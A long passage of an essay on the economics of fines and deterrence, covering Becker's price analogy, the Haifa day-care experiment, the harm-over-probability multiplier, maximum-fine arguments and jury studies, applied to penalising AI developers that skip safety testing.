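Some people objected that fines sell the right to offend. Becker answered that every punishment is a price, whether in money or in months of prison. He also restated the central question of enforcement as how many offences a state should permit, and admitted that this sounded strange. Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, says the economic analysis of law has had "great success" treating a legal sanction as if it were a market price.

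Becker's reply correctly describes calculating offenders, who don't care whether the statute says "charge" or "fine". But it can mislead readers into treating a fined violation like a sale. A customer who pays full price for a coat presumably values it at least that much, so the sale does some good. We can't infer the same when a firm breaks a rule and pays the fine.

Shavell's polluter, which did $25,000 of harm to avoid spending $10,000 on a precaution, shows what is wrong with this. Polluting was worth only $10,000 to the firm, but an onlooker who saw it pay the full $25,000 when caught might conclude that it was worth that much. With a 5% chance of punishment, the firm's expected penalty was only $1,250. A violator's willingness to pay shows that an act was worthwhile only if the expected penalty was at least as large as the harm, and a firm that cannot pay in full never faces such a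 penalty.

With the same firm, stopping the harm can succeed where pricing it fails. If the penalty is the whole $100,000 the firm owns, the expected penalty exceeds $10,000 once the chance of punishment passes 10%, which is enough to make the firm buy the precaution. For the expected penalty to equal the harm, the chance must be 25%. At 15%, the law can stop this polluter but not a similar firm whose precaution cost $20,000, although society would want that firm to stop too. Officials who mean to stop every harmful polluter have to consider the largest gain among the firms they want to deter, rather than the gain of a typical firm.

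### The day-care experiment

Even if a calculating offender would treat a fine as a price, real people may not. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract with parents did not specify any consequence for lateness.

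For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. A babysitter would have earned that in 30 to 40 minutes. The fine was added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels and went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late. The other four centres changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

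Averaging the published figures for each centre gives these results:

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. In the first week of the fine, late arrivals fell slightly in both groups. The increase came over the next three weeks, as parents learned how the new arrangement worked.

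Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents who were late too often risked an unknown response, perhaps even the exclusion of their child. Parents inferred from the fine that the owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and removing it did not make her seem any stricter. This explanation assumes only that parents are selfish and calculating. The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, but once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

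Under the second explanation, a parent who values half an hour's delay at 12 shekels but would feel 15 shekels' worth of guilt would arrive on time. If a fine of 10 shekels replaced the guilt, the parent would come late. A related experiment by the same researchers is consistent with this explanation: people who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who were offered no payment for answers.

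Later writers have tended to remember only the explanation based on social norms. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a 2019 conference paper by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, describes the original explanation as one in which the fine crowded out parents' social motives, and calls it "intuitively powerful". For someone designing penalties, the other explanation, that a fine reveals the worst that can happen, matters at least as much. A company may not feel guilt, but it does read a schedule of fines to learn the worst it faces. If a regulator replaced a vague threat to close down a developer with a published fine of $1 million, the developer might well do less testing.

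The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a small penalty is at worst a weak deterrent, but it is not an argument against large fines. It covered six treated centres in one part of one city, the offence was mild, and parents knew that a teacher would always notice. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and they mention that many American centres charge much more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents. Someone who plans to start with low fines and raise them later should still be wary, because withdrawing the fine in Haifa did not bring back the old behaviour.

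### Punishment as condemnation

Many people think that the penalty for a serious wrong should express condemnation, and that a fine doesn't. A firm that pays $5 billion and moves on seems to have bought permission to do the harm. This objection would stand even if fines deterred perfectly, because it concerns the community's duties to the victims and to its own rules.

Cooter explains the role of condemnation in economic terms. People who have internalised a rule suffer a psychological penalty when they break it, and they will give up something to uphold it. Whether someone behaves well therefore depends partly on how many others do. In one of his examples, a society is stuck with everybody doing wrong, but if slightly more than three quarters of people changed, the rest would follow. A law that people respect might bring about that change without enforcement. Cooter suggests that bans on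 smoking in American airports and rules about cleaning up after dogs worked this way, with rude remarks from bystanders deterring the few who resisted. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (1999) extends the idea to judges, whose anger and indignation signal commitment and help people predict what others will do.

This mechanism may work poorly for AI developers. Cooter's model has a tipping point only if wrongdoing becomes relatively more attractive as more people do it. In a race to market, a developer may gain most from skipping tests when all its rivals are testing, because it then gets ahead of them. In such a case, a law without enforcement brings modest benefits at best under Cooter's model. Condemnation could still matter inside the firm, because engineers who regard skipping tests as wrong may be more likely to refuse to do it, or to report it, than engineers who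 regard the fine as a cost of business.

The objection also applies to the proof that fines should come first, because in that proof a fine and a prison term are interchangeable once they deter equally, whatever each expresses. A state can add some of the missing condemnation at little expense by attaching a criminal conviction to the fine, ordering the conduct to stop, or having a judge say publicly what the firm did and to whom. This will not satisfy someone who believes that no fine can adequately condemn the killing of a million people. That person would have to count condemnation as a separate benefit of prison and weigh it against the cost of each year served.

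## Calculating the fine from the harm and the chance of punishment

The multiplier formula sets the fine, f, so that the chance of punishment, p, times the fine equals the harm, h. The fine is therefore h/p. In Shavell's example, the harm is 100. If the state punishes half of all violators, the multiplier 1/p is 2 and the fine is 200. If it punishes a quarter, the multiplier is 4 and the fine is 400. Either way, violators expect to pay 100, so they go ahead only if the act is worth more than 100 to them.

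p should be the chance of punishment when the offender was deciding whether to act. Judges can easily get this wrong because they mostly see cases that investigators have already solved, where punishment looks certain. A judge who estimates p from the case at hand will leave out the multiplier.

Shavell also expects people to find multiplied fines unfair. Many would think $10 or $20 about right for littering and would object to $200, even if the state catches so few litterers that $200 is the correct fine. An AI developer could make the same complaint about paying several times the damage it did. An economist would answer that the developer knew the odds when it took the risk, but a court may not accept that answer.

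### The smallest fine that stops the act

A state that wants to stop an act, rather than charge for it, needs pf to be larger than the offender's gain, g. The fine must therefore exceed g/p. Suppose that the act doing 100 of harm earns the offender 60:

| Chance of punishment | Fine that charges for the harm (h/p) | Fine must exceed this to stop the act (g/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 200 | 120 |
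| 25% | 400 | 240 |

Any fine in the middle column would also deter this offender, but not someone who gained 150 from the same act. At a 50% chance of punishment, that person would risk a fine of 200, and only a fine above 300 would deter them.

When the gain is much smaller than the harm, a fine based on g/p is easier to set high enough, but this advantage shrinks if the state fines only after harm occurs. The offender then also discounts the fine by q, the chance that the act causes harm, so the fine must exceed g/(pq). The developer in the testing example gained $2 billion by skipping four weeks of tests, which raised the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A fine imposed only after a catastrophe would have to exceed $2 trillion if punishment were certain, and $4 trillion if its chance were 50%. A penalty for skipping the tests, whether or not harm followed, could be far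 smaller.

### Fines that only take back the gain

Some laws base the fine on the offender's gain. American environmental law sets certain penalties at no less than what a polluter saved by delaying compliance, and the federal racketeering statute allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. A fine equal to the gain cannot deter a calculating offender who might escape punishment, because an offender who gains 60 and has a 50% chance of losing it still expects to come out 30 ahead. By the same arithmetic, a fine of twice the profit deters only if the chance of punishment is above one half.

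Even when punishment is certain, fines based on gain fail to deter if a court slightly underestimates the gain, as in Shavell's example. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, calculated how much damage such small errors would do. They imagined a million people, with both the gains from an act and the harms it caused spread evenly from $1 to $100. Courts fined anyone whose harm appeared to exceed their gain. If courts measured everything exactly, fines based on gain and fines based on harm worked equally well, and gains minus harms came to $16.7 million.

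When courts could misjudge the harm and the gain by up to a dollar each, and each person knew the error in advance, fines equal to the gain cut the total by 32%, while fines equal to the harm cut it by less than 1%. With fines equal to the gain, a one-dollar underestimate was enough to make the act profitable, even for someone about to do $100 of harm. When courts could misjudge the harm by up to $25 and the gain still by only a dollar, fines equal to the gain cut the total by 35% and fines equal to the harm cut it by 4%.

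Courts might misjudge the harm of an AI catastrophe by much more than that. But a fine based on harm still deters an act unless the error brings the fine below the gain from the act, and for a catastrophe the fine would usually be far larger than the gain. The more serious problem is that the developer might be unable to pay.

### What p contains when an AI system does the harm

Shavell uses a restaurant that breaks a kitchen safety rule to show how hard it is to estimate p, the chance of punishment. Officials would have to consider the chance of an inspection, the chance that an employee reports the breach and the chance that a customer notices something wrong. Each is a separate route to punishment, so each raises p. He adds that officials can make such estimates more easily if the estimates don't have to be very accurate.

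For an AI harm, punishment depends on a series of steps that must all succeed:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Investigators trace it to a particular model and developer.
3. A court finds that the legal elements, such as fault and causation, are present.
4. Courts are still working and can enforce the judgment.

The chance of punishment is the product of these four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. In an invented example, people are certain to notice a disaster, investigators have a 70% chance of tracing it, victims then have a 50% chance of proving their case, and courts have a 90% chance of enforcing the judgment. This makes p 31.5% and the multiplier about 3.2.

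A catastrophe is hard to hide, so it is almost certain to be discovered, but its link to a firm's AI may be harder to establish. On February 28, 2026, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 120 children. The American military was using a targeting system that ran Anthropic's Claude along with other AI tools. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that the company could not see how the military had used its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not yet released its investigation. Amnesty International USA reported that a Senate committee had voted to limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he released it.

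This was a military operation, and nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the strike or that its developer broke any law. But investigators could face the same difficulty after a civilian disaster, if one company's model ran inside another company's product and a third party held the records.

The third step depends on the legal rule. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that negligence law requires victims to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a developer did all the standard tests and a criminal then got round the safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil compares this with a road accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the risk.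 A court is similarly unlikely to ask whether the developer should have released the model at all.

Weil wants strict liability for advanced AI, which would remove the need to prove carelessness. In the illustration, if that raised the chance of proving the case from 50% to 90%, p would rise to about 57% and the multiplier would fall to less than 1.8. The multiplier should offset only cases in which a liable developer escapes punishment. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took every reasonable precaution isn't liable, so officials shouldn't count its win in court as a failure to punish.

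The fourth step is a formality for ordinary harms, but a catastrophe could leave no working court. The chance of punishment may therefore be low for small harms that nobody notices, higher for large, visible disasters, and low again for the worst ones.

### How mistakes in p change the fine

If officials believe the chance of punishment is 50%, they will fine an offender 200 for a harm of 100. If the true chance is 25%, the offender expects to pay only 50, half the harm. If officials instead estimate 25% when the true chance is 50%, they will set a fine of 400 and the offender will expect to pay 200, twice the harm. In general, the expected fine equals the harm multiplied by the true chance of punishment and divided by the estimated chance.

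Errors in the estimated probabilities also compound. If officials overestimate the chance of tracing the harm and the chance of proving the case by a fifth each, the fine will be about 30% too low.

An error of a few percentage points in p distorts the fine most when p is small. For a harm of $125 billion, lowering the estimate of p from 90% to 80% raises the fine by about $17 billion, while lowering it from 20% to 10% raises the fine by $625 billion.

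Officials who are unsure of p, the chance of punishment, should average its possible values before calculating the multiplier, 1/p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and developers know no more than officials do. The average chance is 50%, so the right multiplier is 2. Averaging the multipliers for 10% and 90% instead would give about 5.6, and developers would expect to pay nearly three times the harm. If developers know their own chances, no single multiplier is right. With a multiplier of 2, those with a 10% chance of punishment would expect to pay a fifth of the harm, and those with a 90% chance would expect to pay almost double the harm.

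### Fines for two disasters

Two imagined AI disasters show the size of the fines the formula produces. In case one, an AI system disables infrastructure and does $125 billion of damage, the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina in the United States in 2005. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses Katrina as a yardstick for this kind of AI disaster. *Costliest U.S. Tropical Cyclones*, a list by NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, counts insured and uninsured losses that would not have occurred without the storm. The $125 billion is in 2005 prices. In 2024 prices it is $200 billion, which would raise every fine for case one by 60%.

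In case two, an AI system causes one million deaths. The testing example used $10 million per death, a round figure for what American regulators call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. At that value, the deaths come to $14.2 trillion.

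| Chance of punishment | Multiplier | Fine in case one ($125 billion of damage) | Fine in case two (one million deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $125 billion | $14.2 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2 | $250 billion | $28.4 trillion |
| 0.1 | 10 | $1.25 trillion | $142 trillion |

The fine for a million deaths is $14.2 trillion even if the state punishes every violator, which is more than any company could pay. Better detection therefore can't bring the fine for the worst disasters down to a sum that a developer could pay. Lowering the chance of punishment from 1 to 0.1 multiplies a fine by ten, while going from case one to case two multiplies it by about 114, so the size of the harm affects the fine more. The chance of punishment matters more in case one, where it might determine whether a very large company could pay in full.

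Case two is a reasonable choice. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and he notes that somebody might use an AI system to spread a worse virus.

### Whether to value deaths this way

The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* illustrates the method with a person who would pay $1,000 to lower her risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people each paid that, they would spend $10 million and could expect to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. The department says it is valuing reductions in risk, not "life as such". It uses the same value for everyone, whatever their age or income.

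Most of the evidence comes from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, and the estimates vary widely. One study the department relied on gave $7.2 million in 2012 prices, and another gave $12.8 million. The department rejected two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high.

Many people dislike putting a dollar value on human life. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that American society "recoils from putting a price on health and life", and recalls a hostile newspaper headline about an attempt under President Reagan. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on soot and ozone prevent. It called its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings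 to Human Health* (2026). Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, told Newsday that valuing saved lives at zero was "unprecedented" and would undermine the case for all health and safety regulation.

Viscusi's objection is especially strong when a fine is based on harm. If officials refused to value deaths, the formula would give a smaller fine for a million deaths than for a flooded city. The value of a life is uncertain, but this hardly changes the result for case two. Halving the value still gives a fine of $7.1 trillion at p = 1, and even $1 million per life gives $1 trillion.

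Regulators designed the figure for small risks, which is a better objection to using it for a million deaths. But deterrence depends on the risk that the developer imposed when it made its choice. If skipping the tests added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over about 340 million Americans, each person's risk of dying would rise by about three in a million. At the department's value, avoiding that increase is worth about $42 per person, or $14.2 billion in total. The method can handle risks of this size, although it leaves out whatever people would pay to avoid so many deaths happening at once.

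### Why extinction breaks the formula

For human extinction, the formula fails in both its numerator, the harm, and its denominator, the chance of punishment. Multiplying eight billion people by $14.2 million per life gives about $114 quadrillion, close to a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody has that much money, so nobody could be willing to pay it. The Department of Transportation warns against using a constant value per life when the payment would take a substantial part of a person's income. At a constant value, each person would have to pay $14,200 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction, which is more than many people earn in a year, and $1.42 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk. The method also counts only what living people would pay for their own safety, so it gives no value to the generations who would never exist.

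Even if the harm of human extinction could be measured perfectly, dividing it by the chance of punishment would not produce a fine. As Weil observes, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, so the chance of punishment would be zero, and dividing by zero gives no answer. A developer would expect to pay nothing, whatever fine the statute set. A court would therefore have to impose any fine meant to deter this risk before extinction occurred.

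## Choosing between heavier penalties and better detection

The multiplier formula gives the fine for a fixed chance of punishment. But a state can change that chance by hiring more or fewer inspectors, so it can reach the same expected penalty by catching many violators and fining them moderately or by catching a few and fining them heavily. Inspectors need salaries, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker saw an advantage in heavy fines and little detection. Few penalty systems take this idea to its extreme, and economists have found several good reasons not to.

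### The case for rare, heavy fines

Shavell explains the proof with people who own $10,000 each:

| Chance of punishment | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $100 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 |

In every row, a risk-neutral person compares the gain from the act with an expected fine of $100. The same people therefore commit the act and do the same harm, but each row requires less detection than the row above. Whenever the fine is below what the offender owns, the state can raise it, cut the chance of punishment in proportion and keep the savings. It has to stop at $10,000, which is all the offender owns, because it can't raise the fine any further to offset another cut.

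This is the proof of the maximum-fine result, which applies even to small harms if the state can set a separate chance of punishment for each offence.

Only the offender's wealth limits how far the state can raise fines and cut detection. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, describes a "conundrum": if penalties have no limit, the state should make detection as rare as it likes and the penalty as severe as deterrence requires. Everyone would then obey, so nobody would suffer the penalty and the state would spend nothing on punishment.

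According to Polinsky and Shavell, Becker saw that combining heavy fines with a low chance of punishment saves money, but much of his analysis assumes fines below the maximum. In 1979, they and others pointed out that his reasoning, carried to its conclusion, leads to a fine equal to everything the offender owns.

The developer in the testing example is worth $100 billion. Skipping four weeks of tests saves it $2 billion and adds $10 billion of expected harm. To create an expected fine of $10 billion, the state could catch half of the developers that skip the tests and fine each one $20 billion. On Becker's reasoning, it should catch a tenth of them and fine each one $100 billion.

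### Why some violations are not worth preventing

The state should set the chance of punishment so that the expected fine is a little less than the harm, because preventing the last few violations would cost more than it is worth.

In a hypothetical example, a million people could each commit an act that does $100 of harm. Their gains from the act are spread evenly between $0 and $200, and each person owns $10,000. Raising the expected fine by $1 costs the state $100,000 in detection. The third column shows the total harm minus the total gain for people who commit the act even though they gain less than $100 from it.

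| Expected fine | Cost of detection | Net harm from undeterred acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| $90 | $9 million | $0.25 million | $9.25 million |
| $80 | $8 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| $50 | $5 million | $6.25 million | $11.25 million |
| $0 | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |

Lowering the expected fine from $100 to $99 saves $100,000. It also leads 5,000 more people to commit the act, but each gains between $99 and $100 from it, so the net harm is only $2,500. The best expected fine in this example is $80. If each extra dollar of expected fine cost the state more than $500,000, the best policy would be not to enforce the law at all.

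Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, similarly concluded that a society aims for as much compliance as it "believes it can afford". He thought the police could solve almost any crime if they tried hard enough, and gave the great English train robbery as an example. States reserve that effort for a few crimes because it is expensive.

This reasoning justifies much less leniency when the harm could be catastrophic. In the example, the first people who are not deterred do almost as much good as harm. But when offenders can pay for only a small part of the harm, those who are not deterred can do far more harm than good. Suppose the state fines developers everything they own for skipping the tests, but catches only 1% of them. The expected fine is $1 billion, so the developer that saves $2 billion skips the tests and adds $10 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $8 billion.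 A chance of punishment just above 2% would have stopped it, and it would be worth spending almost $8 billion on detection to reach that level.

### Why governments fine less than everything

Actual fines are far below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell report that the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and usually added a penalty of 20% to the unpaid tax. Someone who evaded a dollar of tax could therefore expect to pay about two cents. They also say that fines on companies for breaking health and safety rules are often tiny compared with the companies' assets. They think governments could double many fines, cut enforcement and still deter as many people. They may be right about parking and taxes, but there are reasons not to raise fines all the way to the maximum, and some of these reasons are stronger than others for a large AI developer.

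Risk aversion was the first reason that economists worked out in detail for setting a fine below the maximum. Suppose the state raises the fine in Shavell's example from $1,000 to $10,000. Risk-averse people dread the larger fine so much that the state could cut the chance of punishment from 10% to perhaps 0.1%, rather than 1%, and deter them just as well. This saves even more on detection, but the treasury now expects $10 from each violator instead of $100, so taxpayers have to supply the other $90. The violators are no better off, because they pay less on average but bear more risk. If the lost revenue is more than the saving on detection, society is worse off. Polinsky and Shavell proved in 1979 that the best fine can therefore be below the maximum. Shavell suggests that it might be $300 in this example.

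Risk aversion is a weaker objection to maximum fines when the state punishes only wrongdoing, because a developer that runs the required tests then risks a fine only if a court makes a mistake. If courts make no mistakes, the best fine is again the maximum.

Heavier fines also encourage offenders to spend money on hiding what they did. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that this spending can make it wrong to set fines as high as possible. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes his model as one in which the chance of detection rises with the regulator's monitoring and falls with the violator's efforts to avoid it. If destroying test records lowered the developer's chance of punishment by one percentage point, doing so would be worth $200 million to it under a $20 billion fine and $1 billion under a $100 billion fine. Spending on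 concealment is a real cost to society, unlike the fine itself, and concealment also undoes some of the deterrence.

In some models, concealment makes the offence worse. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found that a higher fine, instead of deterring cartels, can lead them to overcharge customers by more, though in their model this happens only where the authorities are more lenient with firms that confess. *Deterrence and avoidance* finds more broadly that extra enforcement, as well as extra punishment, can increase crime when offenders are able to avoid detection. Better detection is therefore safest where it relies on evidence that the firm cannot easily hide.

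The argument for maximum fines is also weaker when some offenders are much richer than others. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991), Polinsky and Shavell showed that the best fine is then generally below the wealth of the richest people, and may be below the wealth of most. If the state cuts detection because the rich can pay more when caught, it deters the poor less, since they were already paying all they could. The same would happen with AI developers of different sizes. A 10% chance of losing everything is an expected fine of $10 billion for a developer worth $100 billion, but only $100 million for one worth $1 billion. If skipping the tests saved the smaller developer $200 million, it would skip them. Deterring it would take a chance of punishment above 20%, however much the larger developer could pay.

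Replacing detection with heavier fines, as in Shavell's table, also relies on people knowing their chance of being punished. If violators treat a 1% chance as no chance, a $10,000 fine will not deter them. If they think it is 3%, the state could get by with even less detection. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken beliefs do not by themselves defeat the case for the maximum fine, since a heavier fine still lets the state save on detection. But these mistakes make it much harder to choose the right combination of fine and detection. Anyone can look up a fine in the statute, but people may take a year or more to notice that the chance of punishment has risen from 10% to 15%. A regulator that supervises only a few AI developers has an advantage because it can tell each of them how often it will inspect.

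Judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty is severe. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) argues that when the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum fine for every offence may then encourage crime. Suppose that courts would convict half of the developers that skipped the tests if the fine were $20 billion, but only 8% if it were $100 billion. Raising the fine fivefold would then cut the expected fine from $10 billion to $8 billion. Courts seem quite likely to be this reluctant if a conviction would bankrupt a company with thousands of employees and no one has yet been harmed.

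Public resistance to fines that seem out of proportion, like the $200 fine for littering, also limits how far heavier fines can replace detection. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, if people would accept a fine of at most $100 for double parking, the state needs a 10% chance of punishment to create an expected fine of $10. With a fine of $10,000, it would need only a 0.1% chance. Limiting fines to what the public considers fair therefore often makes detection more valuable, although it can also make enforcement so weak that it is not worth paying for. The public may see skipping a month of tests as a paperwork failure, even if it added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, so a regulator that took a whole company for it would have to explain why the penalty was proportionate.

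Stigler wrote that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, a developer that would lose everything for skipping one of four weeks of tests has no reason to run the other three.

Punishing innocent firms weakens deterrence, because a firm that might be fined anyway has less to gain from obeying the law. Heavier fines also increase the damage from each wrongful punishment.

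### What jurors and law students thought

In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) ran two studies that tested whether people would raise a penalty because violators usually escape. Both studies were about punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter.

For the first study, a survey firm recruited 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who were eligible to serve on juries. Each read about a child who swallowed allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof, a hospital patient who suffered complications after careless surgery, and a driver who crashed because of faulty steering. In every case, the company made about $150 million a year and had already been ordered to pay $200,000 in compensation. The researchers told participants that companies end up compensating victims in 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such situations. Each participant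 saw all three figures, one per case, and decided how much each company should pay in punitive damages.

As a benchmark, the multiplier formula implies that if one victim in 100 receives compensation, the company should pay 100 times the $200,000 in compensatory damages, or $20 million in total, of which $19.8 million would be punitive damages. The awards below are averages calculated to limit the influence of a few very large awards.

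| How often companies pay | Punitive damages under the formula | Average award in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1,012,000 |

The awards rose very slightly as detection became more likely, though under the theory they should have fallen, and the difference was not statistically significant. The participants came fairly close to the formula when the chance of detection was 1 in 5, probably by accident, and fell short by a factor of about 22 when it was 1 in 100. They could easily have noticed the chance of detection, since it was the only number that changed between versions. They were also told in the instructions that punitive damages were meant to deter as well as punish.

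The second study asked 84 second- and third-year law students at the University of Chicago about two cases. The researchers chose them as a hard test, because students there learn the economics of deterrence in their first year. In the first case, the tax authority had too few agents in Utah and could not hire more, so an official proposed higher penalties there than in California. Three-quarters of the students disagreed with the proposal. In the second, an extremely reckless employer had injured a construction worker, and a jury awarded $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The judge cancelled the punitive damages because the worker was certain to sue and receive compensation. About 84% of the students disagreed with the judge.

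Most students also expected other people to reject both policies. But only 67% expected most others to disagree with the judge's decision, a smaller share than disagreed with it themselves. The researchers suggest that some students thought publicity about excessive awards had turned the public against punitive damages.

These results have limits, several of which Schkade and colleagues point out. The students may have objected to treating Utah and California differently, or may have disliked the tax authority, and they might have accepted a nationwide increase in penalties after a budget cut. The participants in Phoenix never compared two identical cases with different odds, and nobody explained why the odds might matter. The oil company Exxon, which had an interest in how juries set damages, paid for the first study, though the researchers say it had no responsibility for their conclusions.

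Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov found a similar attitude in earlier research. They told people, including a group of judges, that a higher penalty would lead a company to make a safer vaccine or birth control pill. In another version, the higher penalty would lead the company to stop selling the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people chose the same penalty in both versions.

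The theory could still be right about deterrence. The experiments measured what people think offenders deserve, and a company deciding whether to test its products may still multiply the fine by the chance of paying it. But the experiments undermine an assumption behind Becker's trade, that the state can raise the fine whenever it cuts detection. If juries set the penalty and ignore the odds, cutting the chance of punishment from 10% to 1% cuts the expected penalty by about 90%. A government that saved money on inspectors and relied on juries to make up the difference would end up with less deterrence.

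Schkade and colleagues suggest several ways around public resistance. A government could keep the policy quiet, try to persuade people, present it in a way that fits their intuitions, or give the decision to an agency instead of a jury. An agency seems the most workable choice for AI, since estimating the odds of detection takes expertise. Secrecy is the worst, because a penalty can't deter a company that doesn't know about it. A government could also avoid much of the resistance by spending more on detection, since smaller fines would then produce the same expected penalty.

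### Certainty against severity

In the economic model, doubling the fine and doubling the chance of punishment deter a risk-neutral offender equally, but doubling the fine deters a risk-averse offender more. Research on actual crime mostly suggests that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a heavier penalty.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more consistent evidence for the effect of the certainty of punishment than for the effect of its severity. Almost all the evidence on certainty, he added, concerns the chance of arrest, not what happens afterwards in court. Severity does have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that California's "three strikes" law reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20% among people with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years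 to life for another felony.

Polinsky and Shavell offer an explanation for the weak effect of longer prison sentences. Even a short stay brings much of the stigma of prison, and people care less about years far in the future, so doubling a long sentence less than doubles the threat. This explanation does not apply to fines on companies, since losing a second billion dollars probably hurts a large company about as much as losing the first. Evidence that long sentences deter poorly is therefore a weak reason to expect the same of large fines.

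Tax audits are a closer comparison. Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority audited a random half of them, and the following year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both halves. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers and banks reported directly, where there was almost no evasion to begin with. The experiment shows that people respond when detection becomes more likely, and that third-party reporting can leave them little opportunity to evade. It did not vary the fine, so it can't show whether heavier penalties or better detection deters more per dollar spent.

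### Detection when the fine can go no higher

When fines are a small fraction of what a firm could pay, perhaps because a statute limits them, raising them is usually the cheapest way to strengthen deterrence. Once the fine equals the most the firm can pay, fines can deter more only if the chance of punishment rises.

How much better detection helps depends on what the state detects. If the state fines the $100 billion developer for skipping the tests, each extra percentage point on the chance of punishment adds $1 billion to the expected penalty. If the state fines it only after a catastrophe, which skipping the tests makes only 0.1 percentage points more likely, the same improvement adds about $1 million. Money for detection should therefore go mainly to finding dangerous conduct before it does harm.

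Detection methods can be combined. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of exposing a developer that skipped the tests, and legal protection for whistleblowers leads employees to report it in 30% of cases. If the two are independent, the developer's chance of punishment is 44%. With a maximum penalty of $100 billion, the expected penalty rises from $20 billion with audits alone to $44 billion. A developer that stood to gain $50 billion by reaching the market sooner would still skip the tests. If customers also had to report dangerous incidents, and those reports independently had a 20% chance of exposing the same failure, the chance of punishment would rise to about 55%, enough to deter that developer too. Combining methods would help less if they tended to miss the same violations, for example if a developer that could deceive its auditors could also deceive most of its staff.

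Getting information from employees takes little effort because they often already know about a violation. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if a state offers rewards to anyone who finds a violator, too many people may spend time hunting for the same ones, much as too many boats may fish the same waters. This is less of a problem when the reward or protection goes to people who learned of the violation through their work.

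A state can also encourage firms to report themselves. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a violator faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or $100 on average. If the fine for those who confess is $99, violators will confess, and deterrence hardly changes. The authorities no longer have to find them, and may be able to limit the damage. The benefit of limiting damage could be very large for AI, since a developer that admitted skipping tests could still run them, or withdraw the model, before anything went wrong.

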